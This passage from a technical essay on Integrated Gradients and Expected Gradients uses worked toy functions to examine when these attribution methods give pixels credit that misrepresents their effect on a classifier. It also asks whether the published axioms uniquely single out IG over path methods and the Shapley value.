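The points on the straight line are (α, 3α). The eye's value, x₁, is always the smaller of the two, so the output equals x₁ and its derivative with respect to x₂ is zero along the whole line. IG therefore gives x₁ all the credit and x₂, the beak, none. But setting x₂ to 0 takes the output from 1 to 0, so IG misses both the beak's removal effect and its function dependence. IG does agree with the beak's local effect, which is zero because small changes to x₂ around 3 leave the minimum at 1.

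IG measures derivatives on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), where both features grow together. The removal effect depends on a different line, from (1, 3) to (1, 0), where x₁ stays at 1. If the baseline were (1, 0), only x₂ would differ from the input, so Sensitivity(a) would apply. The output would rise from 0 to 1 over the first third of the line, so the average derivative would be 1/3 and x₂ would receive 3 × 1/3 = 1.

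Sundararajan and colleagues discuss this function and call x₁ the critical variable, which is fair because x₁ limits the score. But a user who reads the IG map as a list of the pixels the prediction needs would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't need the beak. This would happen for every image in which the evidence for the beak is stronger than the evidence for the eye.

### Effects that cancel along the line

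A pixel can also raise the output on one part of the line and lower it on another. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁(1 − x₁) + x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and image (1, 1), the derivative for x₁ at position α is 1 − 2α. It contributes +0.25 over the first half of the line and −0.25 over the second half, so IG gives x₁ zero credit and x₂ credit for the whole change of 1.

The derivative with respect to x₁ at the image is −1, so IG misses a local effect as well as function dependence. Removing x₁ has no effect, because f(0, 1) is also 1.

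Cancellation can also give zero credit to a pixel that has a removal effect. An example is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁(1 − 2x₂), where x₂ might be the brightness of the background and x₁ a pixel that counts in favour of a class on a dark background and against it on a bright one. On the line from the baseline (0, 0) to the image (1, 1), the derivative for x₁ is again 1 − 2α, which integrates to zero, so IG gives x₁ no credit. The output at the image is −1, and setting x₁ to 0 raises it to 0, so the pixel has a removal effect as well as function dependence and a local effect.

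Raskutti and colleagues describe the guarantee for IG as one-way because a feature gets zero credit if the function does not depend on it along the path, but zero credit doesn't show that the function ignores the feature.

Exact cancellation requires a coincidence, and a slight change to the image usually removes it. Near-cancellation is more of a concern. At (1, 0.9), the average derivative for x₁ is 0.1, so x₁ receives a credit of +0.1. But the presence of x₁ changes the output from 0 to −0.8. The credit is an eighth the size of that change and has the opposite sign.

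### Does zero credit make an effect unlikely?

Erion and colleagues make a more cautious claim. They write that a feature with small gradients may still strongly affect the output, whereas a feature with zero attribution is "much less likely to have any effect on predictions". They compare small gradients with attributions of exactly zero, which is not quite an equal comparison, and they don't state which networks or images the likelihood refers to.

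For a single image, the gradient and IG can each be zero for a pixel where the other is not. The one-ReLU function at x = 2 has a gradient of 0 and an IG credit of 1, while x₁ in the function x₁(1 − 2x₂) has a gradient of −1 at (1, 1) and an IG credit of 0. An impossibility theorem shows that, for rich enough classes of networks, zero credit is compatible with any behaviour of the network close to the image. Any difference in how likely the two methods are to miss a pixel that matters must therefore come from the networks and images that occur in practice.

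Raskutti and colleagues found some evidence for the claim when they compared maps for ten pictures of a handwritten zero, five that a small network classified with the highest confidence and five with the lowest. Where the network was confident and correct, its output had saturated, so the gradient maps were almost blank. IG avoided this problem. Ten pictures of one digit are a small sample, but IG was designed to fix the problem of saturation.

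Erion and colleagues also ran benchmarks on synthetic data with correlated features. Two of the benchmarks rank features by the absolute size of their attributions. One keeps the top-ranked features and replaces others with their averages, while the other replaces the top-ranked features. Higher scores are better.

| Method | Score when top-ranked features are kept | Score when top-ranked features are removed |
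|---|---|---|
| EG | 0.906 | 0.897 |
| IG | 0.905 | 0.872 |
| Gradient | 0.838 | 0.729 |
| Random | 0.593 | 0.400 |

EG and IG score better than the gradient at ranking features, but these scores do not measure how often a feature with zero credit affects the output. In a linear model, EG gives zero credit to a feature at its average, even if the model uses that feature. Tests that replace a feature with its average cannot detect this error, because they leave such a feature unchanged.

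The claim is easier to defend when credit is combined across many images. In experiments on gene expression and patient survival, Erion and colleagues averaged the absolute credit of each feature over all samples, so that positive credit in one sample could not cancel negative credit in another. In a linear model, this average is zero only if the feature's weight is zero or its value never varies.

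If we could average over every possible image, zero credit under IG with a fixed baseline would show that the function does not depend on the pixel. Suppose a pixel gets zero credit in every possible image, and the function's derivative with respect to that pixel is continuous. For any image in which the pixel differs from its baseline value, each point on the line from the baseline to that image is also a possible image, so the pixel gets zero credit there too. The derivative therefore integrates to zero from the baseline to every point on the line, which means it is zero along the whole line. This holds for every image in which the pixel differs from its baseline value, and by continuity the derivative is also zero where the pixel equals that value.

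If a function depends on a pixel, IG is therefore certain to give that pixel credit in at least one possible image. For example, with the function x₁(1 − 2x₂), IG gives the first feature no credit at (1, 1) but 0.5 at (1, 0.5).

A dataset holds only a small fraction of the possible images, and the images in which a pixel gets credit may not be among them. Suppose the data consist of the points (1, 3) and (4, 6), the function is min(x₁, x₂), and EG uses both points as baselines. x₁ is smaller than x₂ everywhere on the line between the points, so x₂ gets zero credit at both and its average absolute credit is zero. But replacing the 6 in the second point with the 3 from the first lowers the output from 4 to 3. Similarly, a pixel that is black in every training image gets zero credit from EG in all of them, but the network's output may still change a lot when that pixel is bright in a new image.

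## When a pixel that does not matter is certain to receive none

The dummy axiom, which Sundararajan and colleagues call Sensitivity(b), is the counterpart of Sensitivity(a) for pixels that do not matter. Under this axiom, a variable always gets zero attribution if the function does not mathematically depend on it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn spell out that pixel i must get zero credit if, in every possible image, changing it while holding all other pixels fixed leaves the output the same.

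The proof takes one line. If f does not depend on pixel i, then ∂f/∂xᵢ is zero everywhere, so

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ 0 dα = 0

EG averages IG over baselines, so a pixel that receives zero from IG for every baseline also receives zero from EG. The same argument works for any path and, as Erion and colleagues note, for the plain gradient, so the axiom is no reason to prefer IG to the plain gradient. The axiom does rule out the useless rule that satisfies completeness by giving every pixel an equal share, because that rule gives credit to pixels that the classifier crops away.

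The axiom implies that a pixel with non-zero credit must have function dependence. DeGrave and colleagues found that EG highlighted the edges of chest X-rays, so the network's output must have depended on those edge pixels for some images. The credit alone does not prove that they affected the output for the X-ray being explained.

IG gives a pixel zero attribution if the function does not depend on that pixel anywhere along the path from the baseline to the image, as Raskutti and colleagues prove. If the function does not depend on the pixel near the image but does elsewhere on the path, the pixel can still receive attribution, as in the one-ReLU function at x = 2.

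Software can break the axiom when the whole path lies on a ReLU's kink. The function ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ − x₂ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is zero for all inputs. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the input to both ReLUs is exactly zero, so the software sets their slopes to 0 and computes a gradient of (1, −1). It therefore assigns credits of +1 to x₁ and −1 to x₂, although the function depends on neither. This example is contrived, and the problem disappears when x₁ and x₂ differ along the path.

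### Whether trained networks ignore any pixels

We can apply the axiom directly when we know the function. Raskutti and colleagues simulated pairs of features in which the second was a noisy copy of the first and the true function used only the first. Ranking features by their correlation with the outcome gave the copies importance. IG had to give them none, because the researchers applied it to the true function, which ignores the copies. A network trained on the same data would probably put some weight on the copies, and the axiom would then no longer guarantee that they receive zero credit.

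Some pixels cannot affect the output because of how the network reads the image. Suppose the first layer cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, starting at the top left, with no padding. In a 230 by 230 image, 14 patches fit in each direction, and the network never reads the last six rows and columns. These contain about 5% of the pixels, and IG and EG are certain to give them zero credit.

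Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture, usually use every pixel, though not equally often. Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, counted the routes from each pixel to the output. With a 3-by-3 filter, a pixel well inside the picture falls in nine windows of the first layer. A corner pixel falls in four if the network pads the picture with a one-pixel border of zeros, and in one without the border. The differences grow exponentially with the number of layers. But a pixel with few routes can still affect the output, so the dummy axiom doesn't cover it.

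A pixel with a route to the output has no effect on it only if the relevant weights are exactly zero, cancel exactly, or feed units that never switch on. Ordinary training has little tendency to produce these conditions, and *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) argues that ordinary training can leave many weakly relevant features with significant weights. Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to mislead it, pushes most of those weights close to zero and makes IG maps sparser. But those weights need not reach exactly zero, and the supporting theorem covers simple models such as logistic regression, not deep image networks.

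A network can even depend on pixels that never varied in training. In pictures of handwritten digits, a corner pixel may always be black. If black is stored as 0 and each pixel feeds the first layer through its own weight, every training update to that weight is proportional to the pixel's value, which is 0. The weight therefore keeps its random starting value (unless training also shrinks all weights), so brightening the corner in a new picture would change the output.

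Exact zeros are more plausible for a particular image. The first layer of a trained network consists largely of edge detectors, and *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) points out that its ReLUs will probably filter out patches without edges. If the filters have no constant term and black is stored as 0, a filter's response is proportional to the picture's brightness, so a ReLU that is off for the photograph is off along the whole line from a black baseline. A pixel gets exactly zero credit if every ReLU that takes it as input is off. This is unlikely to happen often, because with 64 filters of 3 by 3, an interior pixel feeds into 576 ReLUs. The function still depends on such a pixel, because drawing an edge through it could switch some of the ReLUs on.

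There seem to be no published counts of pixels with exactly zero gradient in ordinary photograph classifiers. The closest report is *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025), which describes networks trained to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. For three convolutional networks, numerical instability made the software report gradients of zero across whole images. Rounding can cause this. In 32-bit arithmetic, a probability of 1 − 10⁻⁸ becomes exactly 1, and its computed gradient is then 0 for every pixel. The three networks were accurate, so those zeros don't mean that they ignored the bubbles.

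A count at one image can't establish the axiom's condition, because the condition concerns all possible images. But one backward pass on one photograph is enough to rule it out for every pixel with a genuine non-zero gradient there. For a typical convolutional network, I expect that to be nearly all of them.

### Pixels that matter only slightly

For pixels that have a little influence, we can replace the dummy axiom with an upper bound. Suppose the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is never larger than e in size on the line from baseline to image. Its average is then no larger than e either, so

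|IGᵢ(x)| ≤ e × |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|

Unlike the lower bound for pixels that matter, this bound doesn't require the derivative to keep one sign, because cancellation can only make the credit smaller. If the derivative stays within e on the lines from all baselines, averaging gives the version for EG:

|EGᵢ(x)| ≤ e × E|xᵢ − x′ᵢ|

This guarantee is useful for a single pixel but weak for a whole picture. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. If these range from 0 to 1, each differs from its baseline by 1, and e is 0.00001, then each value can receive a credit of at most 0.00001 in size. But the sizes of the credits can still add up to 1.5, which is more than the whole range of a probability. Completeness does not prevent this because it fixes only the signed total. For example, credits totalling +1.225 and −0.275 have a combined size of 1.5 but sum to an ordinary 0.95. To keep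 the combined size below 0.01, e would have to be below about 0.00000007.

Whether this matters depends on how we use the credits. If 1,000 values on the object share a credit of 0.95 equally, each gets 0.00095, which is 95 times the largest stray credit, and the map looks clean. But if we add up the credit in each region, a background of 100,000 values could total 1, more than the object's 0.95. Sarpong and Commey describe how XRAI, a method that scores regions instead of pixels, divides each region's total by its area, so a large background with tiny credits gets a low score.

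These credits may also be accurate rather than stray. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) gives the example of a bicycle, which we can still recognise with any one pixel missing, but less easily with a whole wheel missing. Pixels with tiny individual effects can together determine the output, and then a small credit for each is more accurate than zero.

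### Credit from intermediate images

A pixel can also receive substantial credit when it has no effect at all on the output for the image we are explaining. Consider

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ × max(0, 1 − 2x₁)

with baseline (0, 0) and image (1, 1). We can think of x₁ as a pixel on a boat and x₂ as a pixel in the water, which the network uses only when the boat is dim. Once x₁ reaches 1/2, the second term is zero. At the image, where x₁ = 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of x₂. The water pixel therefore has neither a local effect nor a removal effect.

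On the line from baseline to image, both pixels equal α. Over the first half of the line, both derivatives are 1 − 2α, which contributes 0.25 to each pixel's credit. Over the second half, the derivative for x₁ is 1, which adds 0.5, and the derivative for x₂ is 0. IG therefore gives x₁ a credit of 0.75. The water pixel, x₂, gets a credit of 0.25, all from pictures at less than half brightness.

The misplaced credit can be much larger. If we multiply the second term by 4, the outputs at the baseline and the image stay at 0 and 1, but x₂ receives 4 × 0.25 = 1 and x₁ receives 0. IG gives all the credit to x₂, even though we could set x₂ to any value without changing the output, while small changes to x₁ do change it.

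For EG, the result depends on the baselines. Suppose the baseline for the original function is (0, 0) or (1, 0) with equal chance. The water pixel gets 0.25 from (0, 0) and 0 from (1, 0), where the boat pixel is bright along the whole line. EG averages the two and gives the water pixel 0.125. The water pixel is certain to get zero only if the boat pixel is at least 1/2 in every baseline.

Srinivas and Fleuret give a related example in which the ranking of two features changes. Their function is x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With baseline (0, 0), IG gives x₁ a credit of 2.5 and x₂ a credit of 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5), but 10 and 6 at (4, 4). The function is 3x₁ + x₂ around both points, so x₁ has three times the local effect of x₂ at each. IG ranks x₂ higher at (1.5, 1.5) because most of the line from the baseline to that point lies in the region where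 x₂ has the larger weight.

### Whether to call it an error

People usually look at a saliency map to understand the prediction for one photograph. Someone who sees credit on the water will conclude that the water helped produce that prediction, but changing the water would show that it had no effect. The dimmed pictures that produced the credit may also be unlike anything in the training data. Sarpong and Commey warn that the straight line can cross regions where the model behaves erratically. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, similarly object that the line brings in all features at once and often accumulates noisy gradients. Guided IG bends the path for the same reason, to reduce background noise.

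Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, demonstrate the problem on a network that separates two interlocking crescents of points. The network's output is almost flat except at the boundary between the crescents. Points in the same flat region have nearly the same output, so Salek and Enguehard expected them to receive similar credits. But when the line from the baseline to a point ran mostly through the steep region, IG gave one coordinate a large positive credit and the other a large negative credit, which cancelled in the total. Their expectation is open to question, because these points lie in different directions from the baseline and IG measures changes along the whole line. Still, two large credits that cancel do little to explain why the network put a point in one crescent.

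Salek and Enguehard propose a further axiom, that the absolute credits should add up to the absolute change in the output. This is too strong, because large credits that cancel can accurately describe two pixels with opposite effects. In the earlier example of x₁ − x₂, the output is the same at the baseline and the image, so both credits would have to be zero, but every path gives +1 and −1. Their claim that paths chosen to avoid steep regions always satisfy the axiom is therefore false for this function.

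IG can be defended on the grounds that it is meant to measure each pixel's contribution to the rise in output from baseline to image, rather than the effect of changing that pixel in the finished image. The credit for the one-ReLU function at x = 2 also comes entirely from intermediate inputs, and we counted that as a success. A method that used only inputs near the image would avoid crediting the water, but it would bring back the saturation problem.

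Completeness sometimes forces a method to credit a pixel that does not matter. For min(1, x₁ + x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and image (1, 1), either pixel alone brings the output to 1, so neither has a removal effect, and small changes to either have no effect. But the credits must sum to 1, so any complete method must credit at least one of them. IG gives each 0.5, which seems reasonable. Srinivas and Fleuret describe a more general conflict between completeness and maps that depend only on the linear piece of the function around the image. If f(x) = x near both 0.2 and 0.4, such a map must be the same at both points, but with a baseline output of 0, completeness requires the credits to total 0.2 at one and 0.4 at the other.

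Completeness does not require IG to give the water pixel any credit, since credits of 1 for the boat pixel and 0 for the water pixel would also have the correct sum. But the water pixel can substitute for the boat pixel, because the output stays at 1 if we black out the boat pixel and leave the water pixel unchanged. The Shapley value gives the water pixel 0.5, twice as much as IG does.

We can remove this defence by changing the function slightly:

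f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ × max(0, 1 − |4x₁ − 1|)

The second term is now zero when x₁ = 0 as well as when x₁ is 1/2 or more. The water pixel has no effect whether the boat pixel has its baseline value or its value in the photograph, so it isn't a backup, and the Shapley value gives it zero. IG still gives it 0.25, because it affects the output for pictures in which the boat is partly faded in. I think it is fair to call this an error if the map is supposed to explain the photograph, even though the integral is correct. IG is guaranteed to give an unimportant pixel no credit if "unimportant" means that the function doesn't depend on the pixel, but not if it means that the pixel has no local effect or no removal effect.

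### When credit cannot be negative

Suppose that moving any pixel from its baseline value towards its value in the image never lowers the output, wherever the other pixels are between their own baseline and image values. Under the axiom of non-decreasing positivity, no pixel then receives negative credit. Lundstrom and colleagues introduced this axiom to repair a proof about which methods satisfy the other axioms.

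Under this condition, IG never gives a pixel negative credit, because the credit is the integral of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line, and that product is never negative there. A path that reverses direction can produce negative credit. For example, with the function x₁x₂, baseline (0, 0) and image (0, 1), a path could raise x₁ to 1, raise x₂ to 1, and then lower x₁ back to 0. The last step takes the output from 1 to 0, so x₁ gets a credit of −1, even though the function never decreases when either input increases.

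Together with completeness, the condition also limits how much credit can go to pixels that do not matter. If no credit is negative and the credits sum to f(x) − f(x′), no single credit can exceed that difference. If f is a probability, the credits therefore total at most 1, however many pixels there are. But the condition does not ensure that pixels without a removal effect get zero. The function min(1, x₁ + x₂) meets the condition, yet both of its pixels get 0.5 even though neither has a removal effect.

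A ReLU network whose weights, apart from constant terms, are all non-negative meets the condition for its raw score with a black baseline, because brightening a pixel can never lower the score. Ordinary image classifiers have weights of both signs, so the guarantee rarely covers them. But a negative IG credit always means that, at some point on the line, moving the pixel towards its value in the image lowered the output. This applies to the negative credit that Sundararajan and colleagues found inside lesions of the retina.

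For EG, the output must not fall along the path from any baseline in the distribution, as Lundstrom and colleagues point out. This condition is hard to meet when the baselines are photographs, even if the function always rises with brightness. For f(x) = x at x = 0.2, with baselines 0 and 1 equally likely, the two IG credits are +0.2 and −0.8, so EG gives −0.3. A pixel can therefore receive negative EG credit merely because it is darker than the average baseline, even if brightening it would never lower the output.

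## Whether the axioms single out Integrated Gradients

Many methods satisfy both completeness and the dummy axiom, including every path method and the Shapley value, and they often divide the credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore added more axioms and claimed that IG is the only path method that satisfies all of them. If so, anyone who accepted the axioms would also have to accept IG's credits. But their proof has gaps, which later authors closed using axioms that are harder to justify for images.

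### Four more axioms

Implementation invariance requires equal credits for any two networks that compute the same function. Training can arrive at the same function through different weights, and the explanation should not depend on which weights it happened to find. Sundararajan and colleagues test the axiom on this pair:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

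The expressions inside the outer ReLUs differ only when x₁ is below 1, where both outputs are 0, so f and g are the same function. With baseline (0, 0) and input (3, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1, and IG gives credits of 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. DeepLIFT, which replaces the gradient of each ReLU with its average slope between baseline and input, gives 1.5 and −0.5 for f but 2 and −1 for g. In f, the input to the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1, a slope of 1/2. In g, the 1 is subtracted inside the inner ReLU, so the outer ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, a slope of 1. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network in shares, also gives different credits for f and g.

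The problem arises where several signals meet, as x₁ and x₂ do here. The original paper attributes it to the chain rule, which it says fails for average slopes. However, the rule does hold in a chain with one number at each stage, because the intermediate differences cancel.

Linearity requires that the attributions for a weighted sum of networks be the same weighted sum of the networks' attributions. If one network gives a pixel a credit of 0.2 and another gives it 0.4, the average of the two networks must give it 0.3. IG satisfies this because the gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients. So subtracting the "cat" map from the "dog" map explains why a picture scored higher for "dog" than for "cat". Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, defend the axiom by arguing that attribution forces a function into a linear form, so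 it should at least keep the linear structure the function already has.

Two pixels are interchangeable if swapping their values never changes the network's output. Symmetry preservation requires interchangeable pixels to receive equal credit if they also have the same value in the image and the same value in the baseline. For example, if a network first shrinks the picture by averaging two-by-two blocks of pixels, the four pixels in each block are interchangeable. If those four are equally bright, they must get equal credit against a black baseline. Few image classifiers have exactly interchangeable pixels, so for most networks the axiom doesn't directly constrain the credit any pixel receives.

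Affine scale invariance requires that a feature's credit not depend on its units or zero point. A temperature should get the same credit in Celsius as in Fahrenheit, and a pixel should get the same credit whether its values run from 0 to 255 or from 0 to 1. For example, a pixel with brightness 200 and an average gradient of 0.01 has an IG credit of 2 against a black baseline. On the scale from 0 to 1, its brightness is 0.784 and its average gradient is 2.55, so its credit is still 2. The plain gradient violates the axiom because this rescaling multiplies it by 255. To keep IG's credits the same, we have to convert the baseline as well as the image. Many networks subtract the average colour from their inputs, after which a baseline of zeros represents the average colour instead of black.

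### The argument of 2017

Sundararajan and colleagues argue for IG in two steps:

1. Path methods are the only methods that always satisfy implementation invariance, the dummy axiom, linearity and completeness.
2. IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

The claim about path methods comes from economics, where the same problem is called cost sharing. Several participants use a service together and must divide the bill. The function is the total cost, the inputs are the participants' demands, and the baseline is zero demand.

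Suppose two departments share a telephone plan that costs $1 an hour up to a maximum of $12, and they make 10 and 30 hours of calls. IG's formula increases both departments' hours from zero in proportion. At 30% of their full hours, they have used 12 hours in total, and all further calls are free. The departments therefore pay 10 × 0.3 = $3 and 30 × 0.3 = $9.

Aumann and Shapley published the rule behind this calculation in 1974, in a book on games with infinitely many tiny players. *Potential, consistency, and cost allocation prices* (2004) explains that Billera, Heath and Raanan turned the rule into a pricing method. They applied it to internal telephone rates in 1978.

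The rule is closely related to the Shapley value. We can cut the calls into tiny equal pieces, put them in random order, and charge each piece for the cost it adds. With enough pieces, both departments have placed almost the same fraction of their calls at every point in the order, so their demands grow along the straight line. In the same way, IG is the Shapley value of tiny pieces of brightness instead of whole pixels.

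*Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (Friedman, 2004) proves the theorem that Sundararajan and colleagues rely on. If a cost-sharing rule is linear and charges nothing to participants who do not affect the cost, it is an average of path methods, possibly over infinitely many paths.

The argument that symmetry forces a straight line is geometric. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and image (1, 1), the path can be drawn in a square with x₁ across and x₂ up. Lerma and Lucas show in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that the credit for x₁ is the area under the path and the credit for x₂ is the area above it. The two pixels are interchangeable and have equal values, so symmetry requires the areas to be equal. The path x₂ = x₁² violates the axiom because its areas are 1/3 and 2/3.

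A path could weave across the diagonal and still split the square into equal areas, but it would give the two pixels unequal credit for another symmetric function. Suppose the path leaves the diagonal at (0.4, 0.4) and rejoins it at (0.6, 0.6). We change the function to equal x₁x₂ while that product is between 0.16 and 0.36, and to stay constant below and above that range. Now only the detour produces credit, and the pixel with the larger value along it gets less than the other. Because the path does not depend on the function, one such failure rules it out for every network.

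### Where the argument fails

Friedman's theorem gives methods that average over paths. The Shapley value is one such average, with one path for each order in which the pixels can switch from baseline to image. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that the Shapley value satisfies all their axioms, so they claim only that Integrated Gradients is unique among methods that use a single path.

The theorem also relies on conditions that hold in cost-sharing problems but not in image classifiers. Lundstrom and colleagues list four: the cost never falls as demand grows, no share is negative, the function is smooth, and the baseline is zero. In an image classifier, brightening a pixel can lower the score, negative credits are normal, ReLUs make the function non-smooth, and the baseline can be any image.

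Without these conditions, paths that reverse direction are counterexamples. For x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and image (1, 1), one such path goes from the baseline to the image, back to the baseline, and to the image again. On both outward trips it raises x₁ first and then x₂, which gives credits of 0 and 1 each time. On the way back it lowers x₁ first and then x₂, which gives −1 and 0. The total credits are −1 and 2, so x₁ gets negative credit even though raising it never lowers the output. This method satisfies implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and the dummy axiom, as every path method does, but it is not an average of the one-way paths in Friedman's theorem.

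The symmetry argument has a separate gap because the axiom requires nothing of two pixels that differ in the image or in the baseline. Lerma and Lucas built a curved path that becomes straight whenever two pixels start at the same value and end at the same value. The path isn't always monotone, although they describe it that way. Their formula for the path from (0, 0) to (1, 3) gives the first pixel the value 4t² − 3t at position t, which falls below zero before it rises.

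Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give an example of a path method whose paths are always monotone. At position t along the path, a pixel that differs from its baseline value by d has covered a fraction t^(d²) of that difference. Pixels with equal differences move together, so the method preserves symmetry. But for the function x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and image (1, 0.5), the second pixel has covered a larger fraction of its difference at every point between the endpoints. The method therefore credits the first pixel with 0.4 and the second with 0.1, whereas IG gives each 0.25.

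They also tried a stronger axiom, under which swapping two interchangeable pixels in both the image and the baseline must swap their credits. This axiom doesn't single out Integrated Gradients either, because a method can follow the straight line for every image except one and its swapped copy, and give those two paths that are not straight but mirror each other.

Lerma and Lucas see no reason to give up the straight line, since it is the simplest path that preserves symmetry. Simplicity is a sensible reason to use IG, but it does not follow from the axioms.

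### Four sets of axioms that do single out IG

Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim about path methods by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative credit when the output never falls on the way from baseline to image. The method whose path travels from baseline to image twice violates this axiom. They proved that a method satisfies completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and non-decreasing positivity exactly when it is an average of monotone path methods. For ReLU networks, the result holds wherever the credits are defined, as long as the paths do not run along kinks in the network's function.

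The paths and their weights in the average may depend on the image and the baseline, but not on the network. Many methods fit this description, including IG, the Shapley value, and any mixture of the two. Requiring symmetry preservation and affine scale invariance still leaves more than one method, because IG and the Shapley value both satisfy them. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) proves that any method that stretches one path shape to fit each baseline and image is scale invariant, and so is any average of such methods.

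Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then found four sets of conditions that only IG satisfies. They define attributions directly on functions, so each set includes implementation invariance.

| What separates IG from other methods | Other conditions | Functions covered |
|---|---|---|
| The method uses a single monotone path | Symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance | Smooth and ReLU networks |
| Proportionality | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance | Smooth and ReLU networks |
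| Symmetric monotonicity | Completeness, linearity, dummy axiom; for ReLU networks also non-decreasing positivity | Smooth and ReLU networks |
| Credit for a product in proportion to the exponents | Linearity, continuity under Taylor approximation | Smooth functions |

To prove this for single paths, we shift and rescale each pixel so that it starts at 0 and ends at 1, which affine scale invariance allows. All pixels now have the same start and end, so symmetry makes them move together. Changing back to the original units gives the straight line. A pixel that equals its baseline value gets zero attribution on any monotone path, including the one IG uses.

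This rules out the Shapley value only because it uses many paths. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out that a single path takes the least computation, but using less computation does not make its credits more accurate.

Proportionality requires that when a function depends only on the sum of its inputs and the baseline is zero, each input gets credit in proportion to its value. For example, the telephone bill depends only on the total hours of calls, so a department that calls for three times as many hours as another pays three times as much. Affine scale invariance extends the axiom to weighted sums. For a network with a single neuron, each pixel's credit must be proportional to its weight times its value. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality seems more natural for costs than for machine learning.

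The proof for proportionality applies an earlier theorem on cost sharing to networks. The theorem requires a function that rises with every input, but the score of a smooth network may fall when a pixel brightens. Adding a steep enough linear function to the score makes the sum rise with every pixel, and the theorem then implies that the credits for the sum must be IG's. By linearity, subtracting the credits of the linear function leaves IG's credits for the network.

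Symmetric monotonicity comes closest to a statement about importance. It compares pixels by their credit per unit, which is a pixel's credit divided by its difference from the baseline. If one pixel's slope is at most another's everywhere between baseline and image, its credit per unit must also be at most the other's. The two pixels can be inputs to different functions, so comparing a network with a linear function of slope m gives the lower bound we proved earlier for pixels whose slope is always at least m. But the axiom also requires zero credit for any pixel that equals its baseline value, so IG with a black baseline must give no credit to the black parts of the killer whale.

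The fourth set of axioms requires the variables in a product such as x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ to receive credit in proportion to their exponents. A Taylor approximation represents a smooth function approximately as a sum of such products, so linearity gives the credits for the approximation. The continuity condition requires these credits to approach those of the function as the approximation improves. The theorem's wording omits linearity, but the paper's summary lists it, and it is needed to extend the credits from one product to a sum.

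### IG and the Shapley value

The two methods satisfy so many of the same axioms that they are easiest to compare by example. The baseline is zero in every row.

| Function | Input | IG | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(12, x₁ + x₂), the telephone bill | (10, 30) | 3 and 9 | 5 and 7 |
| x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ | (2, 2) | 100/101 and 1/101 of the output | Half each |
| min(x₁, x₂) | (1, 3) | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
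| min(x₁, x₂) | (4, 3) | 0 and 3 | 1.5 and 1.5 |

Under the Shapley value, the smaller department in the telephone bill example pays $0.50 an hour and the larger one about $0.23, although the plan treats all hours alike. The rates differ because the smaller department would pay $10 on its own and the larger one $12, so their charges are proportionally closer than their hours. These unequal rates violate both proportionality and symmetric monotonicity.

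The better way to split x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ between its inputs depends on what we mean by "important", although Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split naive. Raising x₁ by 1% multiplies the output by about 2.7, while raising x₂ by 1% increases it by only 1%. IG's split resembles these local effects. Setting either input to zero removes the whole output, which matches the Shapley value's equal split. The same distinction applies to min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3).

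The last two rows show a property that favours the Shapley value. Sundararajan and Najmi's demand monotonicity axiom requires that if a function never falls when a feature rises, raising that feature never reduces the feature's credit. IG violates this axiom. In the earlier bird detector, with the beak's evidence fixed at 3, IG gives the eye more credit as the eye's evidence rises from 1 towards 3, but no credit once it exceeds 3, even though the network still needs the eye. The Shapley value gives the eye half of the smaller of the two evidence values, which never falls as the eye's evidence rises.

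Sundararajan and colleagues also object to the Shapley value on practical grounds. A 100-by-100-pixel image has 10,000 features, and switching them on in even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network, whereas IG needs at most a few hundred gradient computations. The intermediate images mix pixels from the image and the baseline, and may be unlike anything in the training data. These are good reasons to compute IG instead, but they do not make IG's attributions in the bird example any better.

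### The axioms do not choose the path

The path formula is easier to justify than the choice of path. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that once we have chosen a smooth path, the paper's axioms allow only the path formula. The central assumption is that a pixel's credit depends only on its own trace, meaning its gradient times its speed at each point of the path. The paper also assumes that for any possible trace of a pixel, some function gives that pixel that trace and every other pixel a trace of zero.

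If we replace the network with such a function, pixel i keeps its credit because its trace is the same, and the other pixels get zero by the dummy axiom. By completeness, pixel i must then get the whole change in the new function's output. This change is the integral of the pixel's trace, which is the path formula. But the result depends mostly on the assumption about traces, which already requires that credit depend only on gradients and speeds along the path.

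Zhang and colleagues need another principle to choose the path. They take it from a generative model that moves a reference distribution to the data with the least effort, and they do not claim that this choice is best for every purpose.

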